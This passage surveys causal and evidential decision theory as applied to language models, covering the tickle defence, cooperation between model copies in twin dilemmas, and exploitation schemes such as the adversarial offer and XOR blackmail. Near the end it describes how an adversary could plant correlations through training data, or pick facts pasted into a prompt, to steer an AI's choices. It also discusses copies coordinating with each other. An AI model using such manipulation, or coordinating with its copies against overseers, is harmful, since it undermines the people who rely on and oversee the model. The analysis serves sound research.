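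The agent can't escape by coming to doubt the demon while it deliberates. It began by assigning probability zero to a wrong prediction. If thinking alone raised that probability, a bettor could get a bet on a wrong prediction from the agent for free at the start and sell it back later at a positive price, so the agent would lose money whatever happened. This also limits Huttegger's model, because an agent that is completely sure its copy will match it can't reach independence by letting the two conditional probabilities converge, since that would raise a probability from zero.

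Demski avoids undefined probabilities by requiring the agent to take every act with some small probability. A language model that samples its words often meets this condition already, since an unlikely answer usually keeps some probability. However, the requirement leads to two-boxing only if the predictor can't foresee the rare exceptions. A predictor that shares the model's random seed can foresee them, so the gap remains.

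### Whether agents know themselves well enough

David Lewis accepted the tickle defence for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected, in a 1981 paper that Huttegger quotes, that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person can face a Newcomb problem if something besides beliefs and desires influences their choices, or if they cannot tell before acting how strong their beliefs and desires are.

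Suppose an agent knows in advance that it will maximise causal expected utility after considering whatever it learns. Skyrms proves that the agent must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the agent is certain from the start that it will two-box, and EDT can't assign one-boxing a value that would conflict with CDT. In another of his cases, a "mean demon" penalises whichever act it predicts. Neither act is ratifiable, so an agent that can't randomise can't coherently have this kind of self-knowledge.

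Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is also demanding, because it requires probabilities for every relevant account of what causes what, and few people have these. He thinks it fair to assume an agent who can use each theory if the aim is to compare the two at their best. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that access to one's beliefs needn't be conscious or expressible in words.

A more direct reply for language models is that Demski's version requires only knowledge of a mixed strategy, which an agent might get from experience without understanding its motives. Early in training, Atkinson and colleagues' model described its preferences poorly, but it could still have learned from a table of its past choices how often it picked each option. Lewis's objection is also less damaging to the causal view than to EDT as a theory of rationality. The causal view predicts that evidential reasoners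 behave more causally as they learn about themselves, and Lewis agreed about where that process ends but denied that ordinary agents get there.

### Problems without a dominant act

Two-boxing and defecting are *dominant*, meaning that each does better than its alternative whatever the predictor or the copy has done. Once the act stops being evidence of what they have done, EDT has to choose the dominant act. Sobel points out that this step fails when no act dominates. His example is a cinemagoer who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, only when there is popcorn to sell. The cinemagoer is suggestible, and so regards going to the lobby as a near-certain sign that there is some.

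EDT recommends going. Noticing this inclination gives the cinemagoer further evidence of popcorn, which strengthens the inclination. By the time going provides no new evidence, the cinemagoer is convinced that there is popcorn. CDT recommends staying seated, given an initial belief that there is none. Self-prediction has made the act uninformative, as expected under the tickle defence, but it has also changed the belief on which the choice depends. Sobel returned to problems of this kind in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), where he granted the defence some plausibility for ideal agents but argued that even they would disagree in some problems without a dominant act.

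In *Death in Damascus*, once the agent settles on an act, the other act becomes better. Death reliably predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in that city. Surviving adds 10 to the traveller's utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller flees | −1 | 9 |
| Traveller stays | 10 | 0 |

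If Death is right 99% of the time, EDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so the traveller stays and saves the fare. A CDT traveller prefers whichever act they don't expect to take. On some versions of CDT, deliberation settles on a probability of fleeing at which the two acts are equally good. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but with these payoffs and this accuracy it is 0.449, because the acts tie when Death has a 0.45 probability of being in Aleppo. The argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

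Khan applies Huttegger's model to this problem and finds that the EDT traveller doesn't reach that balance. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's preference depends on the *difference* between two conditional probabilities, which shrinks to zero as self-knowledge grows. Here it depends on their *sum*. EDT is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo given staying, plus the same probability given fleeing, equals 0.9. The two probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, and they converge most naturally by meeting at 0.5, which keeps their sum at 1. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the traveller becomes certain to stay. Other paths could lead to the CDT balance, but only if deliberation went at exactly the right speed.

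Khan's result also gives defenders of the causal view their best reply. The proof shows that in problems with Newcomb's structure, the route deliberation takes makes no difference as long as it ends with the act carrying no evidence. The twin dilemma has that structure, with *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 1, which gives the threshold of 1/2 found above. The failure in Damascus therefore limits the causal view to problems with a dominant act, but its predictions about one-boxing and cooperating with copies still stand.

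Causal decision theorists also deny that the lack of a stable answer counts against CDT. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that CDT gives the right answers even when the agent is sure to regret whatever it does. According to *Dicing with death* (2017), if an agent is still undecided after deliberating, some other mechanism has to break the tie, and that mechanism looks like chance to the agent. If Death can't predict how the tie will break, an undecided traveller survives half the time. A language model's sampler is this kind of tie-breaker, but it can protect the model only if the predictor doesn't have the random seed.

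## The view that self-prediction makes choices more evidential

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that learn what they are likely to do, as in the causal view, but also learn which other agents resemble them. Such an agent uses one set of beliefs to predict both its own actions and everything it will observe. When it considers cooperating, it revises its beliefs about any other player that may be running a similar program, and it chooses as evidential decision theory recommends. If language models work this way, a model that predicts itself as part of the world should cooperate with its copies more readily than one that treats itself as separate from the world.

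### Agents that predict themselves

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, usually treats an agent and its environment as separate. The agent sends the environment an action and gets back a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Meulemans and colleagues combine the agent and environment in a *universe*, which assigns a probability to every possible history of actions and percepts. A universe therefore describes both how the agent behaves and how the environment, including any other agents, responds.

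An *embedded Bayesian agent* doesn't know which universe it lives in. It gives each candidate universe a prior probability and averages their forecasts into a *joint prediction* of what it will do and what it will observe. After each turn, it updates on both its observation and its own action. A conventional or *decoupled* agent updates its beliefs about the environment only on what it observes.

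Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, the agent and another player each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, each cooperates with probability 0.1. The two choices are independent within each universe. A decoupled agent puts the probability that the other player cooperates at 0.5, whatever it does. An embedded agent that cooperates becomes 90% confident that it lives in the cooperative universe, so it puts that probability at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, it puts the probability at 0.18. The evidential gap is 0.64, although neither player affects the other.

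The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under these conditional predictions. This step makes it an EDT agent, and Meulemans and colleagues include the step by design rather than derive it from self-prediction. They prefer EDT to CDT partly because it allows new ways to cooperate, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. A causal decision theorist won't count the extra cooperation as an advantage, since the dispute is about whether that cooperation is rational.

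They also object to CDT on philosophical grounds. CDT treats a choice as an intervention from outside the system the agent is modelling, which they accept when the agent really is outside it. But when the agent's deliberation is part of that system, they think CDT makes the agent ignore evidence that would improve its predictions. A causal decision theorist can reply that imagining an intervention is only a way to compare options, and that the agent can still use all the evidence once it has acted.

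### Functional similarity

*Functional similarity* is the information that the agent's policy and its environment share. For a policy π and an environment ν, with *w* for the agent's prior probabilities, it is

log [ *w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) · *w*(ν)) ]

Suppose that only two policies are possible, always cooperating and always defecting, and that each has a prior probability of 1/2. If the other player is certainly a copy, the probability that both always cooperate is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if their policies were independent. The ratio is 2, so the policies share one bit of information, whereas independent policies share none.

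This kind of similarity can come from a shared origin, as with two instances of one AI model or two organisms with the same genes. It can also arise when agents independently find the same solution to a problem.

Self-prediction doesn't change how an agent treats its copies unless the agent believes they are similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one if its prior makes policies and environments independent. Self-AIXI, an earlier design, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about a copy from its own choice, however accurate its self-predictions become. The evidential view therefore depends less on how well a model predicts its own choices than on whether the model uses the same beliefs to predict other agents.

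The measure doesn't depend on the source of the shared information. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer also makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. An embedded agent that hasn't yet detected the gene would not smoke, as in the standard EDT calculation, whereas an FDT agent would.

### Convergence and the simplicity prior

The convergence results require the agent's prior to give the true universe positive weight, which is called the *grain-of-truth condition*. Because the true universe contains the agent, the agent's hypotheses must include an accurate description of itself. This is hard to arrange when agents model each other. If agent A's policy is missing from agent B's hypotheses, adding it changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best policy. B's new policy may then be missing from A's hypotheses, and adding it restarts the cycle.

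Meulemans and colleagues break the cycle with oracles, mathematical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. They show that suitable oracles exist and that agents using them satisfy the condition. But no computer could run these agents, and all of them must share one oracle.

Under the grain-of-truth condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities for its own actions and its percepts. In repeated games where everyone sees every move, the agents also approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, provided their priors rule out no history. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match everything that actually happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

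Another theorem gives a reason to expect functional similarity in the first place. A *Solomonoff prior* favours simple universes by giving each program a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, but two copies take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under any Solomonoff prior, policies and environments share a positive amount of information on average, and some pairs share arbitrarily much.

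The theorem makes it reasonable for an agent to believe that others may resemble it, but it doesn't establish how probable a copy is. The combined probability of all the other opponents that the prior allows may be larger. Some priors with much shared information even lead to the same predictions, and so the same choices, as priors with none.

### The twin dilemma with an uncertain copy

In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the twin dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Every payoff is one point higher than in the Kimi K2.6 note, so an EDT agent again cooperates when the gap exceeds one half.

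Two identical agents play repeatedly and see every move, but they care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each initially assigns probability α to this. Each assumes that if the other player is not a copy, its policy is an independent draw from the same prior. All policies are deterministic, so each specifies exactly one move for any history.

Copies with deterministic policies always match, while an independent opponent's move is unrelated to the agent's. The evidential gap is therefore the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far. As long as the players have always matched,

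gap = α / [α + (1 − α)*m*]

and the agent cooperates when α > *m*/(1 + *m*). Suppose that α is 0.25, that a random policy defects in the first round with probability 0.5, and that it defects in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.25.

| Round | *m* before the round | Gap | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Cooperate |

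After two matching defections, each agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, and both cooperate from then on. They would have cooperated from the start if α were above 0.5. Agents with a very small α never cooperate. For example, if policies that would defect in every round have a combined prior probability of 0.05, agents with α below about 0.048 defect forever.

Here a record of past choices starts cooperation, whereas seeing one past choice was enough to end it for copies that sample their choices independently. The record covers both players, so each agent can see how alike they are. The agents' policies are also deterministic, so an agent's link with its copy doesn't weaken when it learns about its own policy.

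Cooperation in this game doesn't prove that an agent reasons evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that gives probability α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It cooperates under the same condition as the embedded agent, but does so because it wrongly believes that its cooperation will cause the other player to cooperate. An experimenter who saw only a language model's choices couldn't tell whether evidential reasoning or this mistaken causal belief produced them.

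### Beliefs about the act the agent never takes

After many rounds of cooperation, an agent is almost certain that it will cooperate again. To keep cooperating, it must still believe that its copy would defect if the agent itself defected. But once the agent is certain that it will cooperate, probabilities conditional on its defection are undefined, a technical problem that Skyrms raised for EDT.

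Meulemans and colleagues supply the missing probability with a *conditional completion*. They start from beliefs in which defection has a small probability ε and take the limit as ε goes to zero. In their example, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a player that defects can be sure that the other does too. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

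The answer changes if each player defects with probability ε independently of the other. As ε shrinks, the other player becomes almost certain to cooperate whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperating only 2. In the limit, both sets of beliefs predict that the players always cooperate, so the agent cannot tell from a record of mutual cooperation which set is right. Van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, where the two prisoners slip together, also depends on whether slips are joint or independent.

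In the repeated game, the prior contains only deterministic policies, so an agent that imagines defecting must conclude that its policy isn't the one it thought it had. If the other player is a copy of the agent, the copy has that different policy too.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, an analyst specifies which universes are possible and how probable each one is, perhaps to reflect genetic kinship or a designer's rule that an agent always plays against itself. All the agents use this distribution to judge acts they never take. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if the twins make the same choice in every universe the analyst treats as possible. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria involve behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces. In repeated games where all the agents have the same prior, their behaviour approaches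 that of an embedded equilibrium.

Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little when agents are also unsure about rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then such an equilibrium under some beliefs. An agent that believes cooperating would be disastrous might defect forever and never learn that it is wrong. Treating actions as evidence could make this worse, since an agent may take any departure from its usual policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

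They hope that more exploration would free agents from such beliefs, but it could also end cooperation between twins. Suppose that two copies usually cooperate but each defects at random in 5% of rounds, independently of the other. If the agent's prior satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, its predictions converge to the truth that the other player cooperates 95% of the time whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 and defecting is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90, so an EDT agent would start to defect deliberately. For copies with independent randomness, the convergence theorem thus leads to the same result as the causal view. Cooperation can survive if the copies share a random seed, because they then defect in the same rounds.

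### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Spohn, whose earlier work inspired these equilibria, has also argued that a causal reasoner should take one box. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he explains the idea through Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which he thinks suits it better than Newcomb's problem does. In the puzzle, a scientist will pay someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they actually drink it.

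Someone who leaves the decision until noon has no reason to drink. But someone who decides before midnight should decide to drink, because that decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. Spohn counts people as having decided only if they also intend not to reconsider.

Spohn represents Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the agent's decision to both the forecast and the act. He uses "decision" to mean the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that produces the act. Eells had instead placed a hidden cause behind the forecast and the decision. In both diagrams, an agent that knows its decision learns nothing more about the forecast by acting. But in Spohn's diagram the decision influences the forecast, so a CDT agent should decide on one box and then carry out that decision.

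Spohn doesn't extend this to every case where an act is evidence. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with causal decision theory that a person with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by a route other than smoking, a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke.

He admits that his account of Newcomb's problem has a weak point, because the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has made the forecast, which seems too late for the decision to influence it. He answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, though he concedes that this sounds strange.

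Spohn's diagram sounds less strange for a language model, since training can dispose a model to take one box before anyone shows it the problem. But the model's reasoning during a run doesn't change its weights. If the predictor forecast the answer by running a copy earlier, Eells's diagram fits better, with the weights and prompt as the hidden cause. Spohn's diagram fits a predictor that reads the model's chain of thought and fills the box before the model answers. The reasoning then influences both the forecast and the answer, so a causal reasoner has grounds to settle on one box. It could still gain $1,000 by switching to both boxes at the last moment, so Spohn's condition that the agent not reconsider matters.

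### Knowing one's act and knowing one's resemblance to others

The causal and evidential views can both be right because they concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent's evidential gap narrows when it learns how it usually acts, at least if its copies sample independently, and widens when it learns that another agent resembles it.

The earlier example of sampling copies can include both effects. Suppose the other player has the same cooperation rate as the agent with probability α, and otherwise has an unrelated rate drawn from the same prior. The agent's belief about its own rate is again a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Its choice is evidence about the other player's only if they share a rate, so the gap for a certain copy is multiplied by α:

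gap = α / (*a* + *b* + 1)

The table uses *a* = *b* = 0.1, for an agent that expects to be consistent but doesn't know which option it favours.

| Probability that the other player is a copy | Gap with no record | Gap after seeing one of its own past choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Since the threshold is 0.5, an EDT agent defects if it doubts that the other player is a copy, cooperates once it is confident of this, and defects again after seeing just one of its own past choices. Each change is a rational response to accurate information.

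A record of both players' moves raises α if the moves match, but it also shows the agent its own habits. For deterministic copies, only the rise in α matters, so the record encourages cooperation. For copies that sample independently, the agent's knowledge of its habits eventually matters more, and it defects. Kundu and colleagues' similarity scores are closer to a pure test of resemblance, because they don't tell a model what it usually does.

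### From ideal agents to deployed models

Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealised version of current AI models, which also learn to predict sequences that mix actions with observations. A language model trained on many exchanges between similar agents might learn to predict that if one cooperates, the other will too. It would then have the conditional predictions that an EDT agent needs.

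A model may have those predictions without using them to choose. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with rewards. Meulemans and colleagues note that this stage typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point and strengthens behavior that worked well in past data. It doesn't require the model to predict what its copy will do under each option and pick the better one. Reward training could therefore make a model more or less likely to cooperate without changing what it expects its copy to do.

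A model can still compare its options in a chain of thought, as Kimi K2.6 did when it inferred that the other vendor would also hold its prices. Meulemans and colleagues think their framework could accommodate such reasoning, but their convergence proofs cover only planners that update by Bayes' rule over one unbroken history. They also construct a case in which such a planner, looking a fixed number of steps ahead, satisfies the grain-of-truth condition but never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs.

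Language models are further from the ideal. They learn by gradually adjusting their weights over batches of separate texts. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation of their agents will probably violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

Deployed copies also usually sample their answers independently, which limits how far the theory supports cooperation. The theory gives the strongest reason to expect evidential cooperation when a model knows the other player has the same weights and prompt, and either the two run without independent randomness or the model expects to be consistent but doesn't yet know which option it favours.

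## The view that self-knowledge makes a model easier to exploit

The causal and evidential views predict which option a model will choose as it learns more about itself, while the exploitation view concerns what the model can lose through those choices. If a model acts on beliefs about its own behaviour, someone who knows those beliefs can design an offer that exploits them. Philosophers have constructed such offers against both CDT and EDT agents, but in several of them the agent's beliefs about itself matter less than what other people know about it.

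### Predictable agents and voluntary losses

A party who can predict a model *exploits* it by getting it to accept a loss it would have avoided if it were disposed to decline. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this definition, because a two-boxer misses a million dollars but still leaves with $1,000, and nobody profits at its expense.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives two reasons to care more about voluntary losses than about missed gains. First, every decision theory does badly in a problem that rewards agents simply for following a different theory, so a low payoff is weak evidence against a theory. Second, an agent may never meet Newcomb's predictor, but if it will pay money when it could have declined and lost nothing, other people have a reason to seek it out.

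The definition requires only that someone else predict the model, not that the model predict itself. An opponent with a copy of the weights or a long log of past answers can predict a model that doesn't know its own habits. A model might also know its habits well while facing an opponent who knows nothing about them.

### The adversarial offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. If she predicted box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if she predicted no purchase, both boxes do. She and the buyer agree that her prediction is 75% accurate.

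Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty. The buyer pays $1 for an average return of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, an average loss of $0.25, so an EDT agent declines.

A CDT agent ignores what its purchase would indicate about the seller's prediction. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent buys that box because it expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, but it loses $0.25 on average.

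The seller doesn't need 75% accuracy. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she profits on average by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she fills. At 60% accuracy, the upper limit is $2.50. With $2.25 in a box, the buyer expects to gain at least 12.5 cents but loses 10 cents on average.

### A buyer that foresees its own purchase

Self-prediction seems an obvious protection, since a buyer that knows which box it will take also knows that this box is probably empty. Suppose the buyer is sure it will buy one of the boxes, and the seller, when wrong, always predicts the other box. If the buyer gives probability *s* to taking box 1, then box 1 holds money with probability 0.75 − 0.5*s*, and box 2 with probability 0.25 + 0.5*s*. A CDT buyer then values the boxes as follows.

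| Buyer's probability of taking box 1 | Expected gain from box 1 | Expected gain from box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 |
| 0.25 | +$0.88 | +$0.13 |
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 0.75 | +$0.13 | +$0.88 |
| 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 |

None of the buyer's three acts is ratifiable. A buyer that foresees taking one box prefers the other, much as the traveller in Death in Damascus prefers whichever city he doesn't expect to be in. A buyer that foresees declining prefers to buy, because the seller has then probably filled both boxes and each looks worth at least $1.25.

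In every row the two gains add up to $1, so the better box always appears to offer a gain of at least $0.50. Self-prediction moves the apparent profit from one box to the other without removing it. On the version of CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Joyce, deliberation settles where the options look equally good, as it can for the traveller. Here that happens in the row for 0.5, where each box appears to offer a $0.50 gain. The buyer takes one and still loses $0.25 on average, because its uncertainty about itself doesn't make the seller less accurate.

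The buyer would be safe if it chose at random and the seller couldn't predict the result. She would then be right half the time, and it would gain $0.50 on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking a box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees that the buyer is about to toss a coin. Randomising would then lose the whole dollar, so a CDT buyer would go back to choosing deliberately. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can also work out its choice.

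### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer so that the buyer's prediction of its own choice contributes to its loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will choose on Tuesday.

A CDT buyer forecasts its own future purchase as it would any other event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. That payment is a certain loss, and the buyer could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

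Only a buyer that foresees its own purchase pays this fee. A buyer that wrongly expected to decline on Tuesday would keep its 20 cents on Monday and then lose 25 cents on average on Tuesday. Accurate self-knowledge therefore makes the loss certain but slightly smaller, and the seller would prefer the buyer to decline Monday's offer. The example is therefore weak support for the exploitation view. The buyer's problem is that it can forecast its mistake but can act on that forecast only by paying.

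Planning ahead solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified CDT that follows whatever plan it would have adopted on Monday. It never pays the fee, because buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents whatever the boxes contain. But it can still plan to buy a box, and it loses the usual $0.25 if the seller makes only Tuesday's offer. They also consider a modification that judges each box by the worst of several probability distributions. An agent following it would decline the seller's boxes but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

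In another scheme, self-knowledge makes no difference. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will crash the market unless a trading agent pays $100 million within a day. The crash would cost the agent at least $150 million and would hurt the researcher too, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent known to refuse would therefore not receive the demand. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, and an EDT agent that has received the demand can reason the same way.

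### Paying for good news

EDT agents decline the adversarial offer, but a different scheme works on them. Benya Fallenstein (2014) proposed it in *Exploiting EDT* as a better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, because an AI system would know its own utility function and so could use the tickle defence. In Fallenstein's example, an EDT agent has invested in a company whose chief executive may be about to resign over a scandal. The agent puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and would lose $150 million if there is one. A researcher who can read the agent's source code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't. The message explains all this without revealing which case holds.

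The agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Averaged over all the possibilities, an agent disposed to pay loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while an agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million.

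Yudkowsky and Soares use a domestic version called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

| | Owner disposed to pay | Owner disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
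| No termites | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | Gets no letter, loses nothing |
| Termites | Gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

Termites are equally common in both columns. The only thing the disposition to pay changes is when the letter comes, and it costs $1,000 in every house without termites. According to *termite dilemma*, a short LessWrong entry on the problem, the predictor can go around a town collecting money from EDT agents after checking that their buildings are sound. Someone who refuses to pay gets a letter only if the building is infested, so the letter is a free warning.

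An EDT agent that could commit before any letter arrived would commit to refusing, since that disposition leads to better outcomes. It pays only because it decides after reading the letter. Oesterheld and Conitzer count XOR blackmail among the cases in which EDT recommends different choices before and after an observation.

### Whether knowing oneself stops the payment

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Demski tried to apply the tickle defence. An agent that knows it tends to pay can infer that the researcher predicted payment. When it considers refusing, it should suppose the researcher was wrong this time. A scandal is then equally likely whether it pays or not, so it keeps its money.

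Demski didn't find this convincing. He argued that an agent that supposes it will refuse is more likely to conclude that the researcher foresaw the refusal and wrote because of a scandal. He supported this with an agent that follows a *chicken rule*, which makes it do something else if it can prove what it is going to do. The rule keeps every option possible so that the agent can evaluate them all. It also prevents the agent from proving in advance that it will pay, but the agent remains sure that the researcher's prediction is correct. It therefore still treats its choice as evidence about the scandal, and so it pays.

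The disagreement depends on what the researcher predicted. To separate the cases, suppose the probability of termites is 1% before any letter arrives, and the predictor is right 90% of the time about whether the owner will pay. After the letter arrives, an EDT owner will pay any sum up to $1,000,000 times the evidential gap, which is the probability of termites if she refuses minus the probability if she pays.

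If the predictor forecasts the act itself, with errors unrelated to anything the owner knows, the two probabilities are 0.083 and 0.001. The difference is 0.082, so she would pay up to about $82,000 however well she knows herself. If the predictor reads only her disposition, and she acts in character 90% of the time, how much she would pay depends on what she believed about her disposition before the letter came.

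| Owner's prior probability that she is disposed to pay | Most she would pay if the predictor reads her disposition | Most she would pay if the predictor forecasts her act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $800,000 | $82,000 |
| 50% | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| 90% | $9,900 | $82,000 |
| 99% | $910 | $82,000 |

Demski's version of the tickle defence works for an owner who is 99% sure that she is the paying type. Given the letter, she is almost certain that the house is sound, and refusing to pay would hardly change her mind about that, so she refuses the $1,000 demand.

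Accurate self-knowledge has the opposite effect on an owner who is 99% sure that she is the refusing type. For her, the letter has two equally likely explanations: she has termites, or she was wrong about herself. Her choice is strong evidence about which is true, so she would pay up to $800,000 because paying would indicate that her house is sound. She would refuse to pay $1,000 only if her doubt about being the refusing type fell to about one in 900,000. A model that usually refuses such demands could therefore become more willing to pay after reading an accurate summary of its own record, if it reasons evidentially and the predictor tested it without that summary.

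When the predictor forecasts the agent's act, Yudkowsky and Soares see only one way to stop an EDT agent from paying, which is to make the agent certain that it won't pay. The agent then can't evaluate paying at all. They agree with Joyce that this is a poor defence of EDT, because someone else has to work out the right act first and persuade the agent that it will choose that act.

### False and selective beliefs about oneself

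Persuading an agent that it will do something can also make it choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with their cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it always takes $1. It then regards taking $100 as a sign that a ray has struck, which would leave it $900 worse off, so under EDT it takes $1 and confirms its belief.

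This trap works only if the agent is almost certain that it is disposed to take the $1. With these payoffs, the probability it assigns to lacking that disposition must be less than about nine times the chance of a ray. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the agent must be more than 99.999% sure. A CDT agent takes the $100 regardless of what it has been told about its habits.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an adversary could attack an AI system that follows evidential decision theory. Such an agent will make a bad choice if it believes that agents like itself who make that choice tend to get good outcomes. An adversary might plant this belief through training data, and could in principle use it to produce any behaviour. Introspection can stop the agent from acting on the planted correlation in cases like the smoking lesion, but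 not when the agent believes the correlation is perfect, as in XOR blackmail.

An outsider may not even need to lie to exploit a model. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells describes Sue, who can take box A or box B, one of which holds $100. A predictor has set a red switch and a green switch based on its prediction of her choice and some coin tosses. If Sue looks at the red switch and it is on, evidential decision theory values box A at $100 and box B at $67. If it is off, the values are $33 and $0, so she takes box A either way. If she looks at the green switch instead, she takes box B whether it is on or off.

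Wells objects that this lets an agent manipulate what EDT requires of it. It would also let someone else choose Sue's box by choosing which switch she sees, without knowing how either switch is set. In this example she loses nothing, because each box is worth $50 to her beforehand. But a user who chooses which true facts from a model's record to paste into a prompt has similar influence, and could combine it with an offer that leaves the model worse off.

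### Paying not to know

An agent may pay to avoid information that could lead it to make choices it now regards as worse. Wells's clearest example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can look inside the opaque box before deciding. An EDT agent knows in advance that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. With a predictor that is 60% reliable, looking has an expected value of 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000, while taking one box without looking has an expected value of $600,000, so the agent chooses not to look. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a variant in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless they receive $1, and the EDT agent pays.

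Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that EDT agents can expect to be worse off for learning about their own dispositions as well as about their surroundings. The earlier example of an agent with even odds of being a one-boxer or a two-boxer shows how large the effect could be. The predictor identifies the agent's type perfectly, and EDT values taking one box at $900,000. Suppose someone now offers the agent a file that reveals its type, and the predictor made its forecast without allowing for this offer.

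After reading the file, the agent would take both boxes and get either $1,001,000 or $1,000. These outcomes are equally likely, so reading has an expected value of $501,000. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $399,000 to keep the file closed. But whatever the box holds, the agent would end up with more by reading the file for free and taking both boxes. It pays because it accurately predicts how it would react to the file, and this lets whoever collects the fee exploit it.

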